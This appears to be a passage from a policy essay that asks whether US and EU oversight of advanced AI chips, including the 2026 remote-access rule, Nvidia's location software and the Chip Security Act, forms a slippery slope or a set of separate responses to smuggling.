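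This is level 5, because the government can forbid a use. The rule mostly depends on who the customer is, not on what the chips compute. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that the rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, but not systems that can generate new content. This exemption is harder to apply, because somebody has to know what the customer is running. An exemption meant to spare harmless uses therefore creates a reason to move towards verified use (level 4), as thedavidsj's argument about general-purpose chips would suggest.

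Critics should be as interested in how BIS acquired this power as in the power itself. The bureau had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that, in the new rule, BIS appears to claim broader authority under existing law. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations remarked, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

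The reinterpretation resembles that of "relevant" in Section 215, except that this one was public. BIS invited comments for 60 days, and law firms criticized the reinterpretation within the week. Companies can also challenge it politically. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). By 30 November, Nvidia was implementing the rule worldwide and supporting a law to give the rule a firmer basis.

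The same document formally ended a broader measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It aimed to stop China from obtaining them through other countries, and Nvidia publicly attacked it (Fortune (2025)). In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which never took practical effect. BIS kept one part that extends American jurisdiction to some foreign-made chips wherever they go.

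New oversight can also come with looser export limits, which may give access to buyers who could otherwise get no chips. The January 2026 rule that required chipmakers to identify their customers' customers also opened the way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, after a third-party review (Newsday). The Chip Security Act likewise calls for Commerce to recommend where exporters could have more freedom if their chips carry the new safeguards.

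### A slide, or separate responses to smuggling?

The table classifies each change by its effect on the six levels. It leaves out bills that had not passed.

| Date | Change | Effect | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | US duty to report large training runs | Up to level 3 | Expansion |
| January 2025 | Revocation of that duty | Back to no reporting | Contraction |
| January to May 2025 | US AI Diffusion Rule, issued and then abandoned | None in practice | No change |
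| April 2025 | Montana's Right to Compute Act | Makes levels 5 and 6 harder for the state | No change, but adds a cap |
| August 2025 | EU duties above 10^25 operations | Up to level 3 | Expansion |
| December 2025 | Nvidia reveals optional location software | None for the government | No change |
| January 2026 | US rule on H200 sales to China | More data on buyers, at level 1 | Expansion |
| August 2026 | EU enforcement powers | Up to level 4 | Expansion |
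| 19 November 2026 | US remote-access rule | Up to level 5 for restricted customers | Expansion |
| 30 November 2026 | Nvidia requires its software from some foreign cloud companies | Up to level 2 for their chips | Expansion, by a company |

Six of the ten changes are expansions and one is a contraction. That ratio is weak evidence of a slippery slope, because oversight started from almost nothing and there was little to contract at first. The European steps also belong to a different legal system from the American ones. The changes would support the slippery-slope argument only if an earlier step made a later one more likely.

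The best evidence that this happened is Nvidia's software. In late October 2026, the press began reporting on links between Huang and an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under US criminal investigation for alleged smuggling, which it denies. Huang resigned on 12 November but was back as chief executive by the end of the month, when Nvidia announced the new requirement. Nvidia could not have imposed a tracking tool so quickly if it had still needed to design and test one. This is Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism, and in about a year it turned an optional tool into a condition of business for some customers.

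Foster's plan is evidence that he intends to expand oversight, but so far he has only announced a proposal. He supports the location bill and already wants licences that go well beyond it, and he told MIT Technology Review that the Megaspeed affair had won over colleagues. If Congress takes up his proposal, it will matter whether his colleagues see the location checks as a foundation for licences or as making them unnecessary.

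The remote-access rule is evidence against a slide from lighter measures to heavier ones. It reached level 5 without relying on location checks, and BIS issued it two weeks before Nvidia's new requirement. It mainly needs records of who a data centre's customers are. eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* suggests that the location tool will help to apply the rule worldwide, which is plausible because an auditor has to know how many chips a data centre holds. Even so, the heavier measure would be influencing the lighter one. BIS called its rule "a logical extension of existing controls", meaning the bans on chip sales that began in 2022, so any slope started with export bans rather than with a register or a reporting duty.

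The revisions to the Chip Security Act also fit poorly with the idea that oversight tends to expand. Between May 2025 and June 2026, they removed the bill's references to workload verification and to altering chips, lengthened its deadlines, and made two duties optional. Industry lobbying probably explains much of this, although Nvidia's later shift suggests that such resistance can weaken within weeks when a scandal makes it damaging to continue.

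The American measures were therefore mostly separate responses to smuggling, and one of them came so fast because it had become easier to adopt. Governments could also get some information about where chips were without a standing system. The US government reportedly hid trackers in some shipments, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. In terms of Schauer's comparison, heavier oversight was already fairly likely without the first light steps, because the United States and China were competing over the same chips.

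None of these American steps since 2025 was designed for an AI emergency, and they would be patchy insurance against one. The Chip Security Act would have done nothing about OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because it does not apply to chips in the United States. After a sudden agreement to slow training, it could supply a list of exported chips, but the list would leave out chips in American data centres and those that China had made or smuggled in. The Act would help most with an undeclared cluster abroad, which is close to the problem it was written for.

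A government that used export records in such an emergency would be using them for a purpose nobody had agreed to. Rehman hopes for this, and Koops would call it function creep if it happened imperceptibly. Congress could avoid the conflict in two ways, neither of which is in the June 2026 text. It could name AI emergencies as a permitted use and set the conditions, or it could ban every use except export control, much as Germany restricted the use of its toll data.
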